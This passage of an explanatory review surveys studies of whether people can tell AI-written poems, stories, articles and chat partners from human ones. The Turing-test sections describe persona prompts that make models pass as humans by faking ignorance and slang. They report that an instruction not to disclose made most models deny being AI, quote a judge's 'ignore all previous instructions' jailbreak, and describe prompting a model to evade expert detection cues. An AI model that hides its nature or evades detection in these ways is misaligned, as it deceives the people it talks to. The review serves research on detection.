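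A lack of concrete detail may be a better cue than its presence. The specialists in Wang and colleagues' study became less accurate when new prompts asked for specific details, among other changes. Vagueness may therefore suggest that a model wrote the text from a simple prompt, but detail is weak evidence of a human writer because anyone can ask a model to include it. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which discusses a collection of hotel reviews, warns that detail and polish may both seem revealing, although human writing can contain them and AI writing can be prompted to avoid them.

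A neutral or balanced tone can seem machine-like because no particular person seems to be speaking. Whether it makes readers suspicious depends on the setting. For example, the Vermont students and the Wikipedia editors gave opposite accounts of how AI sounds.

### Warmth in supportive messages

Warmth may not be a dependable sign of a human writer, even in messages meant to comfort or encourage. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* tested coaching messages on people trying to lose weight. Participants found the first set of AI messages impersonal and negative, so the researchers revised them. The revised messages scored clearly higher for helpfulness (a Cohen's d of 0.48) and came close to the human ones.

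Participants judged half of the revised AI messages to be human, and 62.5% of the human-written ones. The published figures for the human-written messages add up to only 90%, so the share mistaken for AI could be between 27.5% and 37.5%. That gives a d' of about 0.3 to 0.6, which means participants were weak at telling the two apart. The revision probably changed more than the tone, so warmth itself may not be why the AI messages seemed human.

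Readers can also feel more empathy for an AI story than for a human one. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, participants rated their empathy for personal stories written by people and by ChatGPT. Stories that ChatGPT wrote in response to the participant's own scored 4.30 on average, compared with 3.96 for human stories. When the researchers instead chose from stories ChatGPT had already written, the AI stories averaged 3.83, compared with 4.01 for human stories.

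These participants rated empathy, so their answers don't show how they would have judged authorship. But the scores are relevant to whether emotional response is a valid cue. A strong emotional response was a sign of AI writing in one comparison and of human writing in the other, depending on whether the model had tailored the story to the reader. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that empathy alone doesn't make a text seem human.

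### Confident and hedged wording

The evidence on confident wording is thin. Chatbots have a reputation for sounding confident, but also for adding caveats and giving both sides of every question. Judges will take "it probably depends" as a sign of a person or of AI according to which habit they have in mind. These opposite judgments could cancel out, as with spelling mistakes.

Tabach measured hedging, but in essays by too few writers to support a firm conclusion. Boggia's argument about confident answers concerns what raters reward, which may differ from what judges think a machine sounds like. Neither study tested whether making a text sound more or less certain, without changing its content, affects who people think wrote it.

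A test of whether a confident tone makes text seem AI-written would be cleaner if it compared "probably" with "certainly" instead of using hedges such as "I think" or "in my experience". Those hedges also add the first person, which makes a text seem more human however confident it is. Without such results, the idea that a confident tone sounds artificial rests mainly on what people say about AI writing, and the reasons people give are an unreliable guide to how they judge texts.

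### Poems that readers liked and credited to people

The best-known evidence on liking comes from poems by ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model. Scimex's *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse* reports that in 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to judge ten poems each, half by human poets and half by ChatGPT. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, and they judged AI poems to be human-written more often than they did poems by famous poets.

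Another 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that poets had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told the third nothing about the author. According to Nature Asia, people who thought an AI was the author gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, whether a poet or an AI had written the poems. People in the third group preferred the AI poems.

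After rating each poem, the 230 people in the third group also guessed its source. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed their answers:

| | AI poems | Human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for "How good is this poem?" (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 4.18 |
| Judged to be human-written | 61% | 55% |

These verdicts give a d' of about −0.15. The effect is small, but response bias can't make d' negative, so readers must have misread at least one cue, taking a sign of human writing for a sign of AI writing or the reverse.

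Porter and Machery think non-expert readers judged who wrote a poem by how much they liked it. ChatGPT's poems were simple and direct, so these readers found them easy to understand and enjoyed them. They expected to prefer human poetry, so they attributed the poems they liked to people and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for nonsense written by AI. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* adds that the AI poems imitated real poets, which probably made the two kinds harder to tell apart.

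The reanalysis supports the link between liking and verdicts. Each extra point in a reader's rating of a poem went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of a "human" verdict, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. Readers rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human poems. If the same slope applies to that gap, liking alone would make "human" verdicts about 13 percentage points more common for the AI poems, but the actual difference was only six. Readers were therefore probably also using some valid cues, which their liking for the AI poems outweighed.

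There is less evidence that readers liked the AI poems because they were easy, since Porter and Machery did not compare easier and harder versions of the same poem. This explanation does fit the side-by-side study described earlier, in which people tended to think the more readable text was the human one.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the praise for the AI poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He could be right about their quality without the experiment being wrong, because a banal poem can be easy to enjoy. In the experiment, participants who wrote poetry themselves were at least as likely as the others to attribute the poems they rated highly to people.

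### Favourite pictures

Ten poems are a narrow basis for a general claim, so Chen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a much larger set of judgements about pictures, which the blog Astral Codex Ten collected in 2024. The blog showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones a human had made. More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60%. Most then named their favourite picture.

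Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether people were more likely to think a picture was human-made when it was their favourite. A simple comparison could mislead, because some people answer "human" more often than others, and some pictures look human to everyone. They therefore fitted this equation:

JudgedHuman(i, j) = β·Favourite(i, j) + α(i) + γ(j) + ε(i, j)

Here i is a person and j is a picture. JudgedHuman is 1 if the person thought the picture was human-made and 0 if not, and Favourite is 1 if the picture was the person's favourite and 0 if not. The term α(i) is the person's general tendency to answer "human", γ(j) is how human-made the picture looks to people in general, and ε(i, j) is the remainder. The coefficient β is the extra chance of a "human" verdict associated with being the favourite, which was 22.1 percentage points.

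The association between liking a picture and judging it human-made was positive for all 50 pictures, and about as strong for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4 points). It was just as strong among people who had never seen any of the pictures, so recognising famous paintings can't explain it. The difference was still 19 to 20 points when each favourite was compared only with similar pictures, to allow for the possibility that people judge every picture in a style they like to be human-made.

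Liking a picture mostly made people more willing to call it human-made and did little to help them tell human-made pictures from AI-made ones. People who had chosen a human-made picture as their favourite judged it human 87% of the time, compared with 65% for everyone else who saw it. For AI-made favourites, the figures were 68% and 46%. People who had chosen a picture as their favourite were therefore more accurate than others when it was human-made and less accurate when it was AI-made, by about the same amount.

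Judges who assume that a human made the works they like are misled more often when people prefer the AI works. AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures, so liking a picture was almost useless as evidence of its source. Readers clearly preferred the AI poems, so liking a poem was evidence that AI had written it.

People rarely gave liking as a reason. They praised the work's beauty, emotion, meaning or creativity in only 1.7% of their written explanations for pictures and 8.5% of those for poems, although they judged the work human in 80% and 90% of those cases, respectively. People who said they had mainly looked for small errors, such as badly drawn hands, leaned towards judging their favourite human as strongly as people who said they had treated good art as human. Looking for technical faults evidently doesn't stop people from being influenced by liking.

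Dislike of AI art did not prevent it either. People with the most negative opinions were the most accurate group overall, at 63.9%, but they recognised an AI-made favourite as AI only 20% of the time. The only possible exception was a group of 63 people who described AI art as their job or greatest passion. Their favourites gained only 7.4 points, but the group is too small for a precise estimate.

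### Does liking change the verdict, or the verdict the liking?

The picture test can't show whether people like a picture before or after they decide a human made it. They named their favourite after judging every picture, so they may have chosen from those they already thought were human-made. The poetry data help because participants rated each poem before judging who wrote it, and liking a poem was still linked to thinking a human wrote it.

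But a reader can suspect AI authorship before giving a rating. The consent page had told participants that the study was about authorship in poetry, so many were probably wondering about the source from the first line. Someone who decides halfway through a poem that a machine wrote it may enjoy the rest less. Chen and colleagues describe an older experiment that varied whether its 65 participants rated images before or after judging their source. The order made no difference, which could mean that each judgement can influence the other or that something else influences both.

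There is good evidence that beliefs about the author can change ratings. In the poetry experiment, people who were told that a named poet wrote the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who were told that an AI did. This is close to the 0.89-point gap between poems that readers took for human and those they took for AI when they weren't told who the author was. In the picture test, the favourite effect was strongest, at 24.8 points, among people who disliked AI art most, as one would expect if people enjoy a picture less when they suspect it was made by AI.

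But the effect was still 16.6 points among people with the most positive opinions of AI art. Aversion to AI can't easily explain the effect in this group, so they may have taken their enjoyment of a picture as evidence that a human made it, though people who admire AI art may still value human work more. A picture may also seem intentional or meaningful to a particular viewer, who then both likes it more and finds it more human. Or people may just want their answers to be consistent.

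Chen and colleagues conclude that it is unsettled whether liking a work leads people to believe a human made it or the belief leads them to like it, because nobody manipulated how much people liked a work. They propose an experiment based on mood research, which found that people stop treating a good mood as information once they notice an irrelevant cause for it. For example, pleasant music could play while people read, and the researchers could remind half of them of it. The reminder should weaken the link between liking a text and judging it human if readers use pleasure as evidence of a human author, but it should change little if the belief comes first.

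### Short stories with true and false labels

Weisberg and colleagues used short stories to test whether people can tell AI writing from human writing, which they prefer, and how labels affect them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each reader whether the story was by a person or an AI, but gave some readers false information.

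AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Readers also rated stories higher when they believed a person wrote them, so AI stories labeled as human-written got the highest scores.

The preprint, *Bot or not*, describes two further experiments in which 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed the source of each. They did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI were right more often, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction were not. dpa reports that only four in ten participants could identify the chatbot's stories. That figure covers only the chatbot's stories, so it doesn't mean participants did worse than chance overall.

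The evidence that a human label raises ratings is stronger than the evidence that readers prefer AI stories. The same stories appeared with both labels, so differences between stories can't explain the label's effect. The preference for AI stories, however, depends on which six stories the researchers chose. Three from each source are too few to show that people prefer AI fiction in general, and adding more readers wouldn't fix that.

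Other experiments have had mixed results on whether readers prefer human or AI stories. Stuff's *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (2024) describes three in which readers found human stories more absorbing than AI ones, regardless of how the stories were labeled. Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026) reports a small Italian test in which 20 library visitors read two stories by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, without knowing that AI was involved. The AI stories scored an average of 7.33 and 7.42 out of 10, and Moravia's scored 6.83. With so few readers, the differences could easily be chance.

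Farrell also compared these scores with translation students' earlier judgments of the same texts. The better the library visitors liked a story, the more human it had seemed to the students. That matches the pattern in the poems, but with only three stories, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

### The penalty for an AI label

The most thorough evidence on labels comes from Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read the same piece of creative writing but received different information about its author. They rated it 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

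*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes several attempts to remove the penalty readers apply to writing they believe is by AI. The researchers compared poems with prose, and human characters with aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge logic and coherence instead of artistic merit. Others first read an article about how capable AI is, or learned the AI's name and gender. Nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Readers were just as harsh when they thought a person had used AI as a tool, and they marked down award-winning human stories when they believed AI had written them.

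Raj and colleagues think readers penalise AI writing mainly because it seems less authentic. Ratings of authenticity accounted for the penalty better than the other explanations they measured. But the same readers rated both authenticity and enjoyment, and someone who enjoys a story less may call it less authentic as a result. The evidence on favourites has the same problem.

The penalty extends beyond fiction and poems. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, tested rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive texts. Without labels, raters could not tell AI text from human text, but they favoured texts labelled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In the study of empathy for personal stories, scores for ChatGPT's stories were about 6% lower when readers knew ChatGPT had written them, while scores for human stories hardly differed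 when readers knew the author.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

News reports often combine these results into a single claim that people can't recognise AI writing, secretly prefer it and are prejudiced against it. Each part needs different evidence, and a study can support one part without supporting the others.

| Study | Could readers tell? | Which did they prefer, apart from labels? | What did an AI label do? |
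|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery, poems | No, slightly below chance | AI | Lowered ratings |
| Weisberg and colleagues, stories | No | AI | Lowered ratings |
| Three story experiments, in Stuff | No figure given | Human | Lowered appeal |
| Raj and colleagues, creative writing | Not the question | Not the question | Lowered ratings by 6.2% |
| Garcia and colleagues, moral justifications | Yes, but less than 75% right | No overall preference | No label in the detection task |

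Readers who can't identify the source may still notice a difference between the texts. The poetry readers clearly saw one, since they rated the AI poems more than a point higher, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who had attributed the best-liked of those ten poems to AI would have done better than chance. By contrast, Garcia and colleagues' participants often recognised the AI justifications but did not agree with them more or less overall.

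The label penalty is not evidence that AI writing is worse, because the text is the same under either label. Raj told Dolan that the 16 experiments don't address the quality of AI writing. A preference among unlabelled texts doesn't show what readers will choose once they know the source, so predicting that choice requires combining the preference with the label penalty. The AI poems led by 1.12 points, and the label made a difference of 0.81. If the effects add up, a correctly labelled AI poem would still score about 0.3 points higher than a human poem with a famous poet's name on it. The AI stories led by only 6% for quality, so with a penalty as large as the one Raj and colleagues found, readers would rate correctly labelled AI and human stories about equally.

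## Cues in live conversation

A judge reading an essay or a poem has only the cues in the text. In a live chat, judges can look for more by choosing what to ask. They can press a partner who gives a vague answer, change the subject, or type nonsense to see how the partner responds. They can also notice how long the replies take.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the paired version of this test, with one human and one machine partner, in 1950. He was interested in whether machines could think, but the test also shows what people expect a human to sound like.

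### A five-minute choice between two partners

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the full results of an experiment they first described in a 2025 preprint. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge chatted with the human partner and the AI on a split screen for up to five minutes. AI replies came after a short delay based on their length, so that speed wouldn't reveal which partner was the AI. The final data cover 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

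GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each ran with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also described an introverted 19-year-old character who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o ran with the minimal prompt only.

The remaining player was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple keyword rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that judges were trying. If judges had clicked at random, they would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time.

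| System | Students picked it as the human | Prolific workers did | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The 73% rate at which judges took the persona version of GPT-4.5 for the human is a firm result. Each judge was paired with that version only once, so the 254 verdicts come from about as many people, and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 78%. The rate corresponds to a d' of about −0.9, which is worse than chance, so judges were taking at least one sign of the model as a sign of a human. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a human, and a model can fit that idea better than most humans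 do.

GPT-4o with the minimal prompt did no better than ELIZA at passing as human, so judges could recognise an undisguised chatbot. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave like the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with 205 new Prolific workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The GPT-5 result is only just distinguishable from chance. Llama and ELIZA fooled these judges less often than they had fooled the Prolific workers who had five minutes (56% against 65% for Llama, and 17% against 27% for ELIZA). The extra time may have helped, but either drop could be due to chance. Even with nearly three times as many messages, judges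 did no better than guessing against the two language models.

Many earlier tests gave the judge only one partner. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a 2023 online game with over 1.5 million players recognised bots 60% of the time after two minutes. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for human 67% of the time. Those rates give a d' of about 0.3, which means that, despite the title, judges could tell the two apart slightly better than chance.

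### What judges asked, and what worked

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about the partner's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked directly whether the partner was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Judges gave similar kinds of reasons. The most common concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or more "humanly" language, followed by the flow of the exchange (23%), such as a partner who kept avoiding questions. Many judges said they just had a feeling.

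Judges were right most often in games where they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). These were not the most popular approaches. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily describe being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training data contain so many descriptions of both.

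The best reasons judges gave were how a partner handled questions and whether the partner lacked knowledge. One judge correctly identified a partner as human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know".

These comparisons don't prove that odd remarks work. Few judges tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The students, for example, asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other strategy. The categories are also rough, since two people who sorted the reasons in the 2024 test agreed on only about half of the labels.

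The best strategy can also change. In 2024, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, but a year later such questions were among the least effective. The two experiments used different models and designs, so improvements in the models may not be the only reason for the change.

Outside an experiment, people seem even less likely to try an odd remark. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next in conversations where they might be talking to an AI. They asked directly whether their partner was an AI in about 31% of their messages, and asked about the partner's life or background in 18%. They used a known weakness of AI systems in only 3%. Asking directly can work if nobody has told the model to hide what it is, but even then some models rarely admitted to being an AI. A single instruction not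 to disclose this cut the rate of honest answers to below 30% in the best models.

Language cues can mislead badly, as a Finnish experiment shows. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 judges each question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. Both answers appeared at once and were about equally long, which removed speed and length as cues. After each pair of answers, the judge said which one seemed human and why. Segersven and Henttonen scored each type of reason from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), counting the least confident verdicts as undecided.

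| What the verdict relied on | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known abilities and limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and situation | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges started with language, the only approach that clearly made them worse at telling the AI from the human. Everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard, and many judges assumed that an AI couldn't write it. Judges cited spoken Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge trusted a partner who had left out a comma and used a slang verb, and disregarded the other partner's advice to buy Bitcoin at 18.

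Verdicts based on AI's abilities and limits had the highest score, but 24 rounds are too few to be confident that they beat guessing.

### Why knowing too much gives a machine away

A chatbot can explain a theorem, translate Swahili and name the capital of Ethiopia in the same conversation, because its training text covers almost every subject. Very few people can do all of that, so a partner who can is probably a machine. Gaps in a partner's knowledge make it more likely that the partner is human.

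Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge asks both partners a question that only 10% of people can answer but an ordinary chatbot answers 95% of the time. If the judge identifies the partner who says they don't know as the human, and guesses when both or neither can answer, the judge will be right 92.5% of the time. If a prompt makes the model claim ignorance as often as people do, the same rule is right 50% of the time. If the model always claims ignorance, the rule is right only 45% of the time, because whenever just one partner gives the answer, it's the human.

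The cue is easy to remove because a model needs only an instruction to say "no idea" to fake ignorance, whereas a person has to look up answers to fake knowledge. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's preprint told the model that it didn't have wide knowledge of the world. The 2024 prompt went further, telling GPT-4 that it was bad at maths, wasn't very knowledgeable and didn't mind admitting it, and that it should not respond to languages its character didn't speak.

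Knowing too little can be just as revealing as knowing too much. A model's training data stop at a certain date, so it may lack last week's news, and it can't see the weather outside. The 2024 prompt therefore included recent events, a list of hit songs, a city, the local time and an instruction for GPT-4 to make an educated guess about the weather. The aim was to match what one ordinary person would know.

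Judges could mistake even the delay before an answer for a sign of human ignorance. One was completely confident that GPT-4 was a person because it had taken a while to "Google Addis ababa". The delay came from a formula that allowed about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply.

A lack of knowledge was still one of the best reasons in the 2025 games, despite such prompts. That result combines all the AI systems, and about half of their games had no persona prompt, so the cue may have worked mainly in those games. A model with a persona prompt may also sometimes show too much knowledge.

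### Knowledge that judge and partner share

Shared local knowledge may be harder for an AI to imitate than general ignorance. Jones and Bergen suggest that their students identified the human more accurately than the Prolific workers partly because they could ask each other about campus slang or good places for lunch. But the two groups also differed in age by about 18 years on average, and the students may have known better how a 19-year-old writes. Most of the students still judged the persona version of GPT-4.5, rather than a fellow student, to be the human.

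In a small test, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026, *Detecting AI Impostors*) had middle school students who knew each other play a group chat game in which each player had an AI double. The doubles ran on the small model GPT-4o mini, had information about the player's hobbies and copied the player's style. At first, students sometimes voted out classmates for using correct grammar. As they played more, they relied less on language and more on things they knew about each other, and they became more accurate. The study can't show whether they improved because they changed cues or because they had more practice.

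Wellyanto and colleagues tested an AI system that imitated one of the researchers and could search ten years of that person's messages. The judges were the researcher's friends and colleagues. In 20 rounds between the researcher and the system, they correctly picked the researcher 13 times. In another ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and the judges picked the system seven times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the set topic, such as what a judge had given the researcher for a birthday. This took away the judges' most obvious advantage, though the system might have found some of those answers in the messages.

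### What readers of a transcript miss

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested how much being able to ask questions helps people tell AI from humans. The study used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test in which each judge talked to one partner, half of them with human partners and half with AI. 109 students who had not taken part in that test each read 50 transcripts. They were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original judges.

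The readers saw all the questions and answers, but they couldn't choose what to ask next or tell how long a reply took. This made little difference with ELIZA, which they recognised as a machine 85% of the time. However, they took the most convincing version of GPT-4 for a human 78% of the time, compared with 51% for the original judges. The readers judged real people to be human 58% of the time, so their d' was about 1.2 for ELIZA and −0.6 for that version of GPT-4.

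Some of the gap may come from differences between the participants. The original judges had found the test through social media and presumably wanted to play, while the readers were students earning course credit, who may have rushed through 50 transcripts. These differences would not easily explain why the students did about as well as the original judges on ELIZA and on real people, and worse only on the language models. The gap is plausible evidence that asking one's own questions helps, but its exact size is uncertain.

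Accuracy was lower on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues point out that the original judges could stop early once they were sure, so the short conversations tended to be the ones with an obvious clue. This is a more likely explanation than that more conversation hurts accuracy.

Many readers first looked for formal language and correct grammar, and later began to suspect partners whose slang seemed excessive or out of place. Their accuracy rose slightly, although nobody told them the answers. But forced slang is an unreliable cue too. In the 2024 live test, judges who mistook a real person for an AI often complained that the person was putting on a persona or was too informal.

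### Does the persona prompt do the work?

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen chose that prompt, and the models to use it with, after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. One could therefore object that the test measured the researchers' skill at writing prompts, and that the models themselves failed.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. Without a prompt, a chatbot would fail the test by admitting that it's an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, and the judges would see no difference. This reply is convincing if the question is whether people can recognise AI in conversation, since anyone who wants to deceive them can write a prompt. It's less convincing as a claim about what models can do unaided. Neuroscience News' *Advanced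 AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports that Bergen accepts that models may be better at appearing human than at working out how to do it.

Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and had it write the prompt, adding only a rule about length. The prompt described a young Finnish adult who used everyday expressions, hesitated, forgot details and didn't know everything. It also included warnings against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

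That undermines the idea that only a skilled human can write such a disguise, but judges may still have had a modest ability to tell the AI from a human. Excluding the undecided, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 35% to 67%. The test also didn't include ELIZA, so it doesn't show whether judges could recognise a weaker program.

Another version of the objection is that the models won with superficial tricks of style. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone can't be enough, because the model has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But if judges treat slang as a sign of a person, a model can win by using more of it than the person does. GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, while the real people had no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instruction.

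The disguise hides only some of the evidence that a speaker is an AI. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to automated judges. The table compares these judges with the people who held the conversations.

| Judge | Right without a persona prompt | Right with one |
|---|---|---|
| People in the live test | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
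| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right about 89% of the time, and the persona prompt hardly affected its accuracy. So the conversations contained valid cues that the human judges missed. These cues were probably not individual words, since a simple classifier trained on word frequencies did no better than guessing. But GPTZero recognised ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised it in every pair.

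## Experienced readers, training and confidence

The judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 missed cues that software later found in the same conversations, but some readers do find such cues. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five freelancers who often write with AI judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

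### Five experts and four other readers

Half of the articles came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and National Geographic. To produce the other half, the researchers gave a model the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length of each article and asked it to write its own version. The freelancers read the articles in five batches of 60, with the titles removed so that they couldn't tell which articles belonged together. They labelled each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. Nobody told them which of their answers were right.

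Four other people, who either hardly used AI or used it for things other than writing, read only the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. They could barely tell the AI articles from the human ones, while the five readers Russell and colleagues call experts rarely made mistakes. The experts wrongly suspected 3.3% of the human articles according to the paper's text, but 4.0% according to its summary table. The figures below use 3.3% because it matches the average of the five experts' individual rates.

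Effort doesn't explain the gap, because both groups had to write a paragraph about every article. Neither does skill with language, because three of the four inexperienced readers worked with text: one was a writer, one did transcription and editing, and one was an English tutor and copywriter. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots every day. In this very small group, neither working with text nor using AI daily was enough on its own.

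The researchers designed the later batches to be harder to identify. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. Two batches came from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-pro to avoid everything in it, which they call "humanization".

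| AI articles by | AI articles recognised | Human articles suspected | Average accuracy | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 94.7% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 92.0% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 95.3% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 88.0% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, humanized | 74.0% | 7.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 60 |

The first three columns are averages of the five experts' individual results. On average, an expert was right about 91% of the time over all five batches. The figure of one error in 300 is for the group's majority vote. The one article the majority got wrong was about the search for a hidden planet in the outer solar system.

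### What the experts noticed

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the experts' 1,500 explanations into categories, after checking its sorting against their own on a small sample. An explanation could mention several kinds of clue.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Lists of three, "not only … but also" |
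| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes, little variety |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, predictable writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds alike, and like the article |

The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They suspected any fancy or uncommon word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. They thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, but the human articles had more errors. They also treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to suspect many news articles written by people.

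The experts gave these reasons themselves, so the reasons may leave out part of what influenced their verdicts. But some of their clues were demonstrably good. One expert noticed that the same names kept turning up, and an Emily or a Sarah did appear in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether the quotations sounded like speech. Experts also pointed out that journalists readily repeat "says", while o1-pro kept switching to verbs such as "notes" and "explains".

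The experts mentioned AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o's original ones. GPT-4o did the paraphrasing, so it may have added more of the words it tends to use. Vocabulary also misled the experts at times. When they wrongly suspected that a human-written article was AI-generated, they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, usually because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

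The results for the humanized articles suggest that the experts knew more than they had written down. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to find AI articles, it caught only one of the 30 humanized ones, which o1-pro had written to avoid the guidebook's signs. Yet four of the five experts recognised between 87% and 100% of them. They may have spotted listed signs that o1-pro had failed to remove, but they also found new ones. For example, the humanized articles gave people titles such as "Dr." much more often than the human articles did.

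### The expert who trusted informality

The other expert, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, recognised 93.3% of the paraphrased articles, but only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones.

o1-pro used contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually", and the copyeditor took these as signs of a person. They had never mentioned formality in their explanations for the Claude and paraphrased batches. It appeared in 66.7% of their explanations for the first o1-pro batch and 83.3% for the humanized one. Informal writing had been a reasonable sign of a human author while the AI articles were stiff. When the model changed, the cue lost its validity, and without feedback the copyeditor had no way to find out.

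They kept some of their ability in the first o1-pro batch. They labelled only five articles as AI-written, and all five were. This gives a d' of about 1.2 and a strong bias towards answering "human". In the humanized batch, they labelled only one article as AI-written, and a person had written it.

The remaining four experts recognised 95% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and 92.5% of the humanized ones, so one person accounts for most of the decline in the table. But one of the four became more suspicious in the last batch and wrongly labelled seven of the 30 human articles as AI. Another had trouble earlier with Claude's articles, recognising 80% of them and suspecting 30% of the human ones. This expert relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, which overuses different words from ChatGPT. However, three others who had never used Claude recognised nearly all of its articles.

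### Experience or selection?

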